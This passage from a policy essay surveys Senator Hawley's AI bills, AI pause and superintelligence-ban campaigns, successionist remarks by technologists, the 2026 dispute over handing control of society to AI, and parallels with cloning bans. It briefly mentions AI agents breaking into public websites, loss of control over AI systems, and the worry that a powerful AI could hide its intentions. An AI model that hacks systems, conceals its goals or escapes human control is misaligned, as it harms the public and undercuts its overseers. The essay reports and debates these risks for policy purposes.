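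Hawley differs most from the earlier critics in his focus on power. Kass mainly feared what free people would choose to buy. Hawley blames "tech barons" who want to rule, which gives him an opponent voters already dislike. He also talks about harms that people can see or expect soon. He mentioned America's 3.5 million truckers, Meta's internal rules allowing chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and a teenager who killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT. He left out embryos, which had divided Congress in the debate over cloning.

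Hawley's connections to Kass's Council are indirect. None of the conference's best-known speakers on AI had served on the Council. First Things, which had defended the Council's work, later printed one of Hawley's speeches. Clare Morell, who spoke at the conference about technology and the family, works at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, which published The New Atlantis in the journal's early years. Eric Cohen, the journal's founding editor, had been a consultant to the Council.

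### The other speakers

Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute opened the conference by saying that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism", according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Her remarks were closer than Hawley's to the old bioethics debate. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) reports that she told young men on the "Tech Right" who were intrigued by lab-grown CRISPR babies to throw away their phones and talk to more girls.

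Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wanted much more than Hawley did. In his speech, he called for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and for treating its developers as traitors to the species. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller (2025) describes the speech as an attempt to find allies on the right, because most people who campaign on AI safety lean left. He put the chance that superintelligence would soon doom humanity at well over 50%. But he had noticed that many listeners find extinction too speculative, so he spent most of his time on what would happen if people survived. He said superintelligence would take every job, out-compete husbands and wives as a companion, and become a false god. He also compared AIs that copy themselves to immigrants who would never assimilate.

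Kaj Sotala, a reader on the forum LessWrong, liked the idea of reaching out to conservatives but thought Miller was also demonising the AI safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists", a community that includes many safety researchers, among the people who worship a coming machine god. Sotala expected conservatives who believed Miller to discount the people who had studied the risk most carefully. Miller answered that moral stigma was the main power his side had, and that technical safety work often served to make the companies look responsible. Stigma might make some engineers leave, but a coalition that wants the law to require safety tests will need people who know how to run them.

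Not every speaker at the conference was hostile to AI. Dean Ball, the lead author of the White House's plan for AI, spoke on the same panel as Morell and described a bright but fragile future.

### What Hawley asked for

Hawley ended his speech by asking that most jobs be reserved for humans, including driving and giving advice on critical medical treatment. He wanted people to own their data and be able to sue companies that take it. He also asked for government inspection of the most advanced AI systems, reports whenever a company replaces a worker with a machine, and protection for children. He wanted Congress to leave the states free to pass their own AI laws. None of these measures would restrict life extension, genetic modification or uploading, and he did not ask for a ban on superintelligence.

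He has sponsored bills on most of these subjects. He promotes six of the bills in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports a seventh, which Hawley wrote with the Democrat Chris Murphy.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | July 2025 | Stop companies from training AI on copyrighted works without permission | Not enacted |
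| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing | Not enacted; sponsors sought a vote in September |
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Let people sue AI developers under product liability law | Not enacted |
| GUARD Act | October 2025 | Ban AI companions for minors; punish companies whose chatbots solicit children for sex or self-harm | Passed committee 22–0 in April; not enacted |
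| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Make large employers report layoffs caused by AI | Not enacted |
| GRID Act | February 2026 | Make data centres supply their own power | Not enacted |
| Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents | Autumn 2026 | Make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack into systems | Not enacted |

A transhumanist legislator could vote for every one of these bills. The AI Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to addressing the fear that machines will displace people. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says that developers who failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The incidents the Act covers include loss of control over an AI system, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But losing control of an AI would be a disaster whatever its developers thought of transhumanism, and the reasons given in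 the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) are national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and healthy markets.

Actual incidents have helped that bill more than any quotation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, cited 2026 attacks in which AI agents broke into public websites when they pressed for a vote. Kass had a president who wanted to ban cloning, but President Trump had just called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had warned against smothering innovation. At a hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September, his fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised keeping up with China.

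The GUARD Act has the broadest support, and Hawley used the testimony of bereaved parents to argue for it. He blames pressure from technology companies for the lack of a Senate vote. His best chance of a law this year may be a bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin that is not mainly about AI and would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the bill is part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's yearly defence bill. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in January will lapse, and Republicans will then lose their Senate majority.

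Hawley's clearest success on AI came before the speech, in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. He had opposed the ban, partly because it could have overridden state laws protecting children online.

### June 2026

Nine months after the conference, Hawley addressed about 500 people at a gala for American Compass, a populist conservative think tank. According to The Dispatch, the speech implicitly rebuked Vice President JD Vance for his closeness to Silicon Valley investors. In the version First Things published as *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*, Hawley never uses the word "transhumanism". He calls AI "a tool" and says it is not inherently evil.

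Hawley also drops Huxley and starts instead from the Puritans who sailed to Massachusetts in 1630 and, in his telling, swore a covenant to live in liberty under God. He uses this history to argue that Americans have often put people before money, as when Abraham Lincoln gave public land to settlers or the labour movement won the eight-hour day. He then turns to jobs, data centres and children. He supports any technology that helps commercial drivers but opposes replacing them, and he wants workers to have rights over how their employers use AI. He would stop companies from building more data centres until they agree to supply their own power and protect local water.

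Hawley still thinks that a few powerful men want to remake society without asking anyone. In his op-ed that month, he cited C. S. Lewis's warning in *The Abolition of Man*, which Kass had also drawn on, that the conquest of nature ends with some men conquering others. But this argument applies to employers who automate warehouses as well as to billionaires who want to live forever. Hawley may have stopped using the word "transhumanism" because it meant little to the union members and Democrats whose support he needed, though he has not said so.

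### A fringe idea and a useful enemy

Some on the right had questioned the term from the start. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia*, published soon after the conference, called transhumanism a "fringe notion" and said Hawley needed a frightening enemy to sell his pro-union politics, much as earlier conservatives had used communism. The article accepts protections for children and their data but opposes limits on automation, arguing that robots could pick fruit and build houses in place of immigrants, and that China would pull ahead if America held back. It also criticizes the use of the term for both ordinary technological progress and Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for his elaborate efforts to avoid aging.

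The complaint about the term is fair. Bovard had defined transhumanism as the belief that technology can extend people's abilities beyond their current limits, and many people who believe that don't want to stop being human.

Transhumanism has few adherents, but calling it "fringe" understates its influence, given who invests in embryo editing and who attended the "Worthy Successor" symposium. Johnson may be harmless, as the article says, but he doesn't run an AI company. Still, embryo editing and AI successors are different projects with different supporters, and Hawley did not show that either explains why companies are building AI. Profit and competition with China explain much of it.

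The charge that Hawley was using transhumanism as a convenient enemy fits his legislative record. His bill on copyrighted works came two months before the speech, and he has kept sponsoring AI bills since he stopped mentioning transhumanism. But that doesn't make him insincere, as he raised human frailty again in the Compact interview, where no bill depended on it. More likely, he believes what he said about limits and has found that other arguments win more votes.

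The article also predicted that warnings about a transhumanist menace would not move Trump's supporters. Nothing since has contradicted that, but AI's effects on their own towns have moved many voters. In Festus, Missouri, the council approved a $6 billion data centre despite hours of questions from residents about electricity and water, and voters then removed every council member who was up for re-election. After Republicans lost heavily in the November 2026 midterms, Hawley called for a moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). It lists possible allies in the Senate, including Bernie Sanders on the left and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican whose complaints are about electricity demand and tax breaks.

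## AI pause campaigns and technologists' remarks about replacing humanity

Senator Hawley had to go back to 1957 for his main quotation. Campaigners who want to pause AI or ban superintelligence have more recent remarks to quote, since several prominent technologists have said that machines will replace humanity, and a few have said that this should happen. Bill Joy was already citing such remarks in 2000.

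### Joy and McKibben

Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems when Wired published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when Ray Kurzweil told him that people would merge with robots or become them. Joy then read Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec thought that species almost never survive meeting a superior competitor, and he expected robots in a completely free market to wipe out people, as North American mammals had wiped out most South American marsupials.

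Kurzweil looked forward to this future and Moravec was at peace with it, but Joy was alarmed that people who understood the machines thought it would happen. He estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for Moravec's robots.

Joy also quoted a passage from Kurzweil's book about people who come to depend on machines so gradually that they eventually can't switch the machines off without destroying themselves. He was troubled to find that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had badly injured one of Joy's friends. The passage describes something close to handover, except that nobody decides to give up power.

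Joy was most afraid of things that copy themselves. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and large factories, but an engineered virus or a self-copying machine could spread from one small laboratory. He therefore wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Inspectors would check that laboratories had complied, and scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath. He cited as a precedent America's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons.

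John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and his co-author Paul Duguid replied that Joy had imagined technology changing while society stayed the same. They pointed out that protests had already slowed the spread of genetically modified crops. But those protests happened because people like Joy had raised the alarm, so the example supports him more than they intended. Kurzweil agreed that many of the dangers Joy described were real but thought that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian government. He preferred narrow limits, such as not building tiny machines that can reproduce in the wild.

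Bill McKibben's *Enough* (2003) also quoted Moravec and Kurzweil. The book is mostly about genes, and McKibben's firmest demand was a ban on heritable genetic engineering. His main argument about intelligent machines was that a society can refuse a technology, as the Amish do, and as Japan did when it largely gave up guns for more than two centuries. Japan is an awkward example. It could manage with few guns because it had ended its civil wars and kept most foreigners out, and it began rearming soon after American warships arrived in 1853. A country that gave up AI while its rivals kept developing it would be vulnerable to them, as Japan was to the Americans.

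Congress did not restrict any of this research. In December 2003 it authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The same act lists "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the ethical and social concerns the programme had to consider, presumably because nanotechnology might provide faster hardware. Joy's essay probably helped bring the subject to legislators' attention. But the act required only research and public discussion, and did not prohibit laboratories from building such an AI.

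### The letter, the statement and the bill

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

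The letter mentions the replacement of humanity once, in a rhetorical question about whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It presents replacement as a danger and doesn't claim that anybody wants it. It quotes OpenAI, but for a cautious remark that independent review of new systems might become important at some point. It also objects to unelected technology leaders making such decisions for everyone, which is an argument about consent.

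No leading laboratory paused, and no government intervened. Musk incorporated his own AI company that same month. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, regrets having welcomed the letter, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He thinks the letter also weakened a better statement from May 2023, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the May statement, which didn't commit them to any particular action.

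In October 2025 the institute published a narrower proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. A short preamble notes that leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence and lists fears about it, from economic obsolescence to extinction, but does not claim that anyone wants to replace humanity.

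Some signatories came closer to the subject in the comments that Hardin (2026) collected for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Prince Harry wrote that AI should serve humanity, "not replace it". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, said that companies were racing toward AI "designed to replace people". Aguirre was attributing a purpose to the companies, though his phrase is true in the ordinary sense that they hope to sell machines that do people's jobs. Neither man quoted a successionist. The institute did not take up successionism until the Pro-Human AI Declaration in early 2026, which refers to an "influential fringe".

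The institute relied on a poll to show a lack of consent. In the poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent of the race, including people who had no opinion. The 64% figure is a fairer measure of opposition, and it is still a large majority.

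Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was pleasant to sign only because it left out how a ban would work. He thought a worldwide ban would need a global body with dangerous powers. Tegmark answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a public statement, but a legislature would have to define the terms of a ban.

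In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, released a summary of their proposed ban, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It counts an AI as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. An AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The act would also halt development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

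The first definition is very broad. Most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, but an AI that only matched people at many tasks would meet this definition, and a prosecutor could argue that existing models already do. The second definition is closer to the danger the sponsors describe, but it is harder to test because nobody can safely let an AI try to overthrow the government.

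Sanders and Casar base their case for banning artificial superintelligence on its danger and on who gets to decide. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the aim was to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Their summary doesn't mention successionists. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

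Sanders's earlier bill to halt data centre construction opens with a list of technologists' remarks, which the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reproduces. Musk says that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and compares AI to "summoning the demon". Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar workers within five years. Sanders quoted their warnings but not their hopes, much as Joy had done with Moravec. A warning from somebody who makes money from AI is fairly good evidence of danger because it runs against that person's interest, though sceptics answer that such warnings also promote the product by making it sound powerful.

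| Text | What it would stop | When the limit would end | What it says about replacement | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months or more | Presents it as a risk | No leading laboratory paused |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Lists disempowerment and extinction among people's fears | No law |
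| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Never, for superintelligence | Bans any AI capable of disempowering humanity | Not enacted |

The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it in January.

### Remarks by Page, Sutton and Musk

Successionist remarks appear mostly in essays, interviews and social media posts. The best known comes from Google co-founder Larry Page. Vox recounts that in 2015 he accused Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. No recording exists, but Tegmark was there and describes a late-night argument at a party in California in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). By his account, Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let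 digital minds go free.

Musk has told the story for years to explain why he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google. The public therefore knows Page's most famous opinion through two men who disagreed with him, one of them a competitor. The story is probably accurate, since they agree on the main point and Page has not publicly disputed it. But the argument was private and took place more than ten years ago, and Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019. Tegmark published the fullest account, yet left it out of both the letter and the statement that his institute sponsored.

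Richard Sutton's opinion is much better documented. In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded in 2023 for a conference in Shanghai, he argued that people should prepare for the succession and not fear it. That year Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. It quotes Sutton and Page in a passage about people who might release an uncontrolled AI on purpose.

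Hendrycks and his colleagues use such remarks more carefully than most. Plans for AI safety usually assume that whoever builds a powerful system will want to keep it under control. If even a few people with access would prefer to set it free, a reliable method of control is not enough, and somebody also has to decide who may use the system. This argument works even if successionism is unpopular. But Sutton has only given talks and interviews, and has not proposed releasing anything in secret. His remarks support better security and licensing at AI companies more directly than they support a ban.

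On 5 October 2026, Musk replied to a post on X about him already discussing superintelligence in 2014. He wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk had made the same comparison in 2014, when he hoped that humanity would be more than a bootloader.

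Torres (2026) collects the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Musk, the world's richest man, was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, who had called for a worldwide shutdown at the National Conservatism Conference, said that Musk had thrown away his mask. Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, asked two of Musk's defenders whether they agreed that humanity had been a bootloader for a successor species. Teslo wrote more cautiously that Musk, who first took up AI to fight Page's successionism, "seems to now have made peace with this possibility".

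One sentence can hardly support more than Teslo's reading. Musk didn't say that people should die out, and a bootloader stays on the computer after it has run. He has also long argued that people should connect their brains to computers to keep up. But he called it a success, and because he owns an AI company, his opinion matters more than that of almost anyone else who has made such a remark. Ball's use of the remark also deserves some suspicion, since Musk's company competes with OpenAI, which Musk had sued.

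In her Vox essay, Sigal Samuel describes the successionists as believing that it would be wrong even to align AI with human values, which would put them at odds with most AI companies as well as the pause campaigns. She argues that they are building real political power, and points to the circle around Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement. Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Altman once told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me".

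Altman's post reads like a joke, and people who invest in Verdon's computer company may just want faster computers. These connections show that powerful people find the movement appealing, but not that they want humanity to end. Samuel thinks successionists are at least asking the right question, so she calls for a new humanism to help us decide which changes to ourselves are worth making, rather than for a ban.

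### The dispute over handover

The argument that broke out in November 2026 was largely about who in the industry wanted to hand control to AI. Nobody involved proposed that humanity should disappear.

Ball had raised the subject at Harvard on 22 October, when he said the AI industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the main force in society. AI would become better than people at running companies and governments, and so would end up running them. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published his text, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views are his own.

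He said he despised this consensus. His main evidence against it was that anyone who held it ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment than there is now, had they been told what AI can do today. That is a reason to expect slower change, but it isn't evidence about where the change will end. Ball partly conceded this when he said that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go "out the window" if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

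Ball hoped that people would instead use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". He meant to reject transhumanism, but his phrase is quite close to the movement's first definition, Julian Huxley's "man remaining man, but transcending himself", from 1957. This shows how little anyone can learn about what a speaker wants from the word "transhumanism".

Altman also said that month that losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be a terrible sales pitch for AI, even in exchange for a cure for cancer. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports both remarks.

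Neither man named a company, but three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that they were attacking a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with discussions there told Mills that some employees had come to think humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old company slide that had emerged in a lawsuit and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

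Mills took four examples from Amodei's statements. Amodei had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies had them. He had predicted that AI systems would lead scientific projects and give orders to human researchers. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

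Mills's first three examples are about particular kinds of work, although one of them, autonomous weapons, is alarming. Only the last is about governing, and Amodei offered it as one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. Mills also reported his view that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Her examples show that Amodei expects to delegate a great deal, but they don't support the headline's phrase about surrendering free will.

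Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions faster. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, describes the main distinction in his reply, between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report.

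His distinction is real, and one way to apply it is to ask whether people could take the authority back. A city could ban driverless taxis next year, but it would find it much harder to remove an AI that ran its courts and electricity, particularly if nobody else still knew how to run them. But a society could reach the second situation by delegating one task at a time, which is roughly what Kaczynski's passage describes. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a similar fear, that within a couple of decades nobody will understand the systems that run the world, although nobody will have formally handed them over.

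Building the next AI is the hardest case for Amodei, because it is a task that also affects who will hold power later. He acknowledged this, writing that "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own. He didn't say where the limit should be. Anthropic had meanwhile told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

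Everyone in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic's shares had begun trading a week earlier, and Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in the Axios story was largely code for OpenAI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while building much the same products as Anthropic. He had a point, because neither Altman nor Wang named anything their companies would stop automating.

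Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to an endorsement of handover was a 2023 slide, which he doubted the company had fully approved. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has also rejected the silent consensus. But Mowshowitz doesn't think these denials settle much. He argues that the companies know handover is unpopular and have no better plan for what happens after they build a superintelligence.

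Williams replied on 5 December that he did not believe Amodei. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Colleagues' statements are good evidence about a company, which investors and voters might care about more than its chief executive's private opinion, but they are much weaker evidence of what Amodei himself thinks. Amodei's essays do predict that AI will do nearly everything better than people, and Williams may be assuming that someone who predicts this must want AI in charge. Ball's lecture is a good warning against that assumption.

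The dispute was useful to people who want AI companies to slow down. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) argues that it hardly matters which executive is sincere, because they are all trying to build machines that make people obsolete and "no one voted for this". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, made the most practical request, which was that companies report to the government how much of their own research they have automated. A regulator could act on such reports without having to determine what Amodei believes.

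### What Torres thinks the word hides

Torres's complaint about the word "successionism" is partly aimed at journalists. Torres says the common plan in Silicon Valley is to create or become posthumans and then let them replace our species. An article that attacks only successionists makes everyone else look like a defender of humanity, including people in AI safety who hope to become posthuman.

Torres has evidence for the first step. Altman joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that proposed to preserve customers' brains so that they could later be turned into software. Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has described a good future in which digital minds live in enormous computer simulations.

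The second step is mostly Torres's prediction. Torres accepts that someone could want the first without the second, which Torres calls the "coexistence view", but considers this totally implausible. Torres argues that posthumans would run everything and have no reason to keep ordinary people, who would use up resources and offer nothing in return. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but still counts him among the "pro-extinctionists".

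A safety researcher who hopes to upload one day could reply that wanting to upload does not mean wanting everyone else gone. The researcher might support uploading only for volunteers, with legal protection for everybody who declines. They could add that people have never been doomed merely because they were useless. Most societies support people who will never work, and the first posthumans would have parents and friends who had not uploaded. If coexistence failed anyway, the researcher would have made a terrible mistake without being an extinctionist.

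That reply addresses the accusation about motives better than the danger. Friendship between the first uploads and their families might not last a thousand years, and ordinary people would depend on the goodwill of beings much stronger than themselves. Annas had the same worry about genetically enhanced people. Torres is also right about the effect on readers. Someone who has read only about Sutton and the "Worthy Successor" symposium would be surprised to learn what Altman and Yudkowsky hope for.

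Still, a campaign that took Torres's advice would have to turn away some of its most committed supporters, beginning with Yudkowsky. Supporters of a ban already disagree about how long it should last. Many people who hope for a posthuman future can sign the 2025 statement, because it leaves open building superintelligence later. Scott Alexander defended the statement against Ball's criticism. But in October 2026 he wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", so he could hardly support the bill from Sanders and Casar.

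## What carries over to AI and what does not

Leon Kass wanted a permanent ban on cloning, whereas Scott Alexander objects to any ban on superintelligence that has no way to end. The technologies also differ in how valuable they are, who wants them and how easily someone could hide them. The table compares the AI campaigns with the earlier ones.

| Technology | Hopes that campaigners quoted | Restriction sought | Result | How long it lasted | Likeliest cause |
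|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning, US | James Watson and Bentley Glass on children free of inherited disease | Permanent federal ban on all cloning | No federal ban; 17 state bans by 2015 | Most early state bans survived | Dispute over embryo research in Congress; disgust and concern for embryos in the states |
| Embryonic stem cells, US | None; Bush cited Huxley's novel | No federal money for destroying embryos | Dickey-Wicker rider, 1995; Bush's rule, 2001 | Bush's rule ended in 2009; the rider outlasted it | Anti-abortion movement |
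| Patents on human organisms, US | None | Ban on such patents | Rider in 2004, permanent law in 2011 | Still in force | Anti-abortion support; low cost to industry |
| Cloning and altered children, UN | Lee Silver, Gregory Stock and James Hughes on designed children | Binding treaty | Declaration on cloning, 2005 | Never binding | Demand to outlaw research cloning too |
| Enhancement, US | Watson, Stock and unnamed "evangelists" | New regulator and a few bans | No law | – | Consumer demand; no organised allies |
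| Heritable genome editing, Europe | None prominent | Ban on changes that pass to descendants | National laws from 1990; Oviedo Convention, 1997 | Still in force | Memory of eugenics |
| Heritable genome editing, US | None prominent | No clinical trials | Rider, 2015 | Renewed every year so far | Safety; keeping the rule cost little |
| AI, Hawley's bills | Julian Huxley on humanity transcending itself | Testing, liability, protection for workers and children | None enacted | – | Too early to say |
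| AI, pause and ban campaigns | Richard Sutton, Larry Page, Elon Musk and an unnamed "influential fringe" | A pause, later a ban on superintelligence | No law | – | Too early to say |

Supporters of most of the restrictions that lasted rarely quoted enthusiasts, while the campaign against enhancement quoted several and won no restrictions. Legislators therefore didn't need to hear about anyone's posthuman hopes to restrict these technologies. But this doesn't show that quoting enthusiasts does harm, because there are only a few cases, the same people worked on several of them, and campaigners may turn to alarming quotations when they lack a strong ally or an obvious victim.

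### The argument over human clones

People debating whether to pause AI cite cloning as a technology that the world seems to have given up. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett distinguished past moratoriums that scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, from those that became lasting bans. He put human cloning and heritable genome editing in the second group.

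Barnett feared that an AI pause would end up there too. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI for more than a decade. Even a short pause might never end, because nobody could prove that a powerful AI wasn't hiding its intentions. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent withdrawal. Barnett thought that a long delay to AI would deprive people of cures and wealth.

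Yet he doubted that the world could keep up a pause for more than a few decades without something like a global police state. He estimated that the computation needed to train a human-level AI might eventually cost about $1 million at 2023 prices. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, and in computer vision, better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued, the cost of training a given system would fall tenfold in roughly two years, so a government would have to watch more and more people.

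Jeffrey Heninger, who had been collecting examples of technologies that people chose not to develop, replied that autumn. He pointed out that regulators had made American nuclear plants so expensive that no plant started after 1978 opened until 2023. Someone who heard in 1978 that this gap was coming might have expected a war or an Orwellian state to cause it. Heninger listed other technologies that societies had held back under ordinary governments, including geoengineering, medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, the cloning of soldiers and the genetic modification of people. He expected progress in algorithms to slow sharply during a long pause because money and talented people would move to other industries.

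Heninger's list shows that a society can go without a valuable technology and remain free. The entries on biotechnology are among the weakest, though, because for most of the period nobody could clone a soldier, and an army that could would have had to wait eighteen years for the clone to grow up. Most of his examples cover about fifty years, so he thought they were much weaker evidence about a pause of a thousand years.

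One of Barnett's readers put the case for a taboo more bluntly, asking how many human clones had been born even without a police state to prevent it. Barnett accepted that a taboo might stop AI for decades but thought it unlikely. Several well-funded companies were already trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and as far as he knew that had never been true of cloning. He also expected AGI to bring larger rewards, and sooner. It relies on the same chips as video games, and he did not think many people felt disgust at GPT-4. Finally, one rich person might need to train such a system only once, because anyone could then copy it.

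The reader answered that governments would at first have to control only very large collections of chips, and that people might feel disgust when robots took their jobs. But he conceded that the lack of agreement about the danger was "a massive problem", and that it might take a catastrophe to bring about agreement. Barnett had the stronger argument on cloning. Clonaid and a few fertility doctors were never the equivalent of OpenAI, and weak demand explains the absence of human clones at least as well as the taboo does.

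Max Tegmark has used the cloning example most prominently. In Lisbon in November 2024, he argued that society can have useful AI without AGI, just as it can have vaccines without allowing human cloning. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that he also cited Richard Sutton and Marc Andreessen as people content with an AI nobody controls, and promised to fight for his son's future against any "digital eugenics dude" who thought robots were worthier. He combined the cloning precedent with these examples, much as the earlier campaigns had linked cloning to eugenics.

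A year later he made a stronger claim in an interview, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said that scientists and the public decided in the 1970s that cloning was disgusting and might cost us control of our species, so it became stigmatised and then illegal. He asked how many clones the presenter had met on the street, and said that somebody could make a great deal of money from a million improved clones of the presenter.

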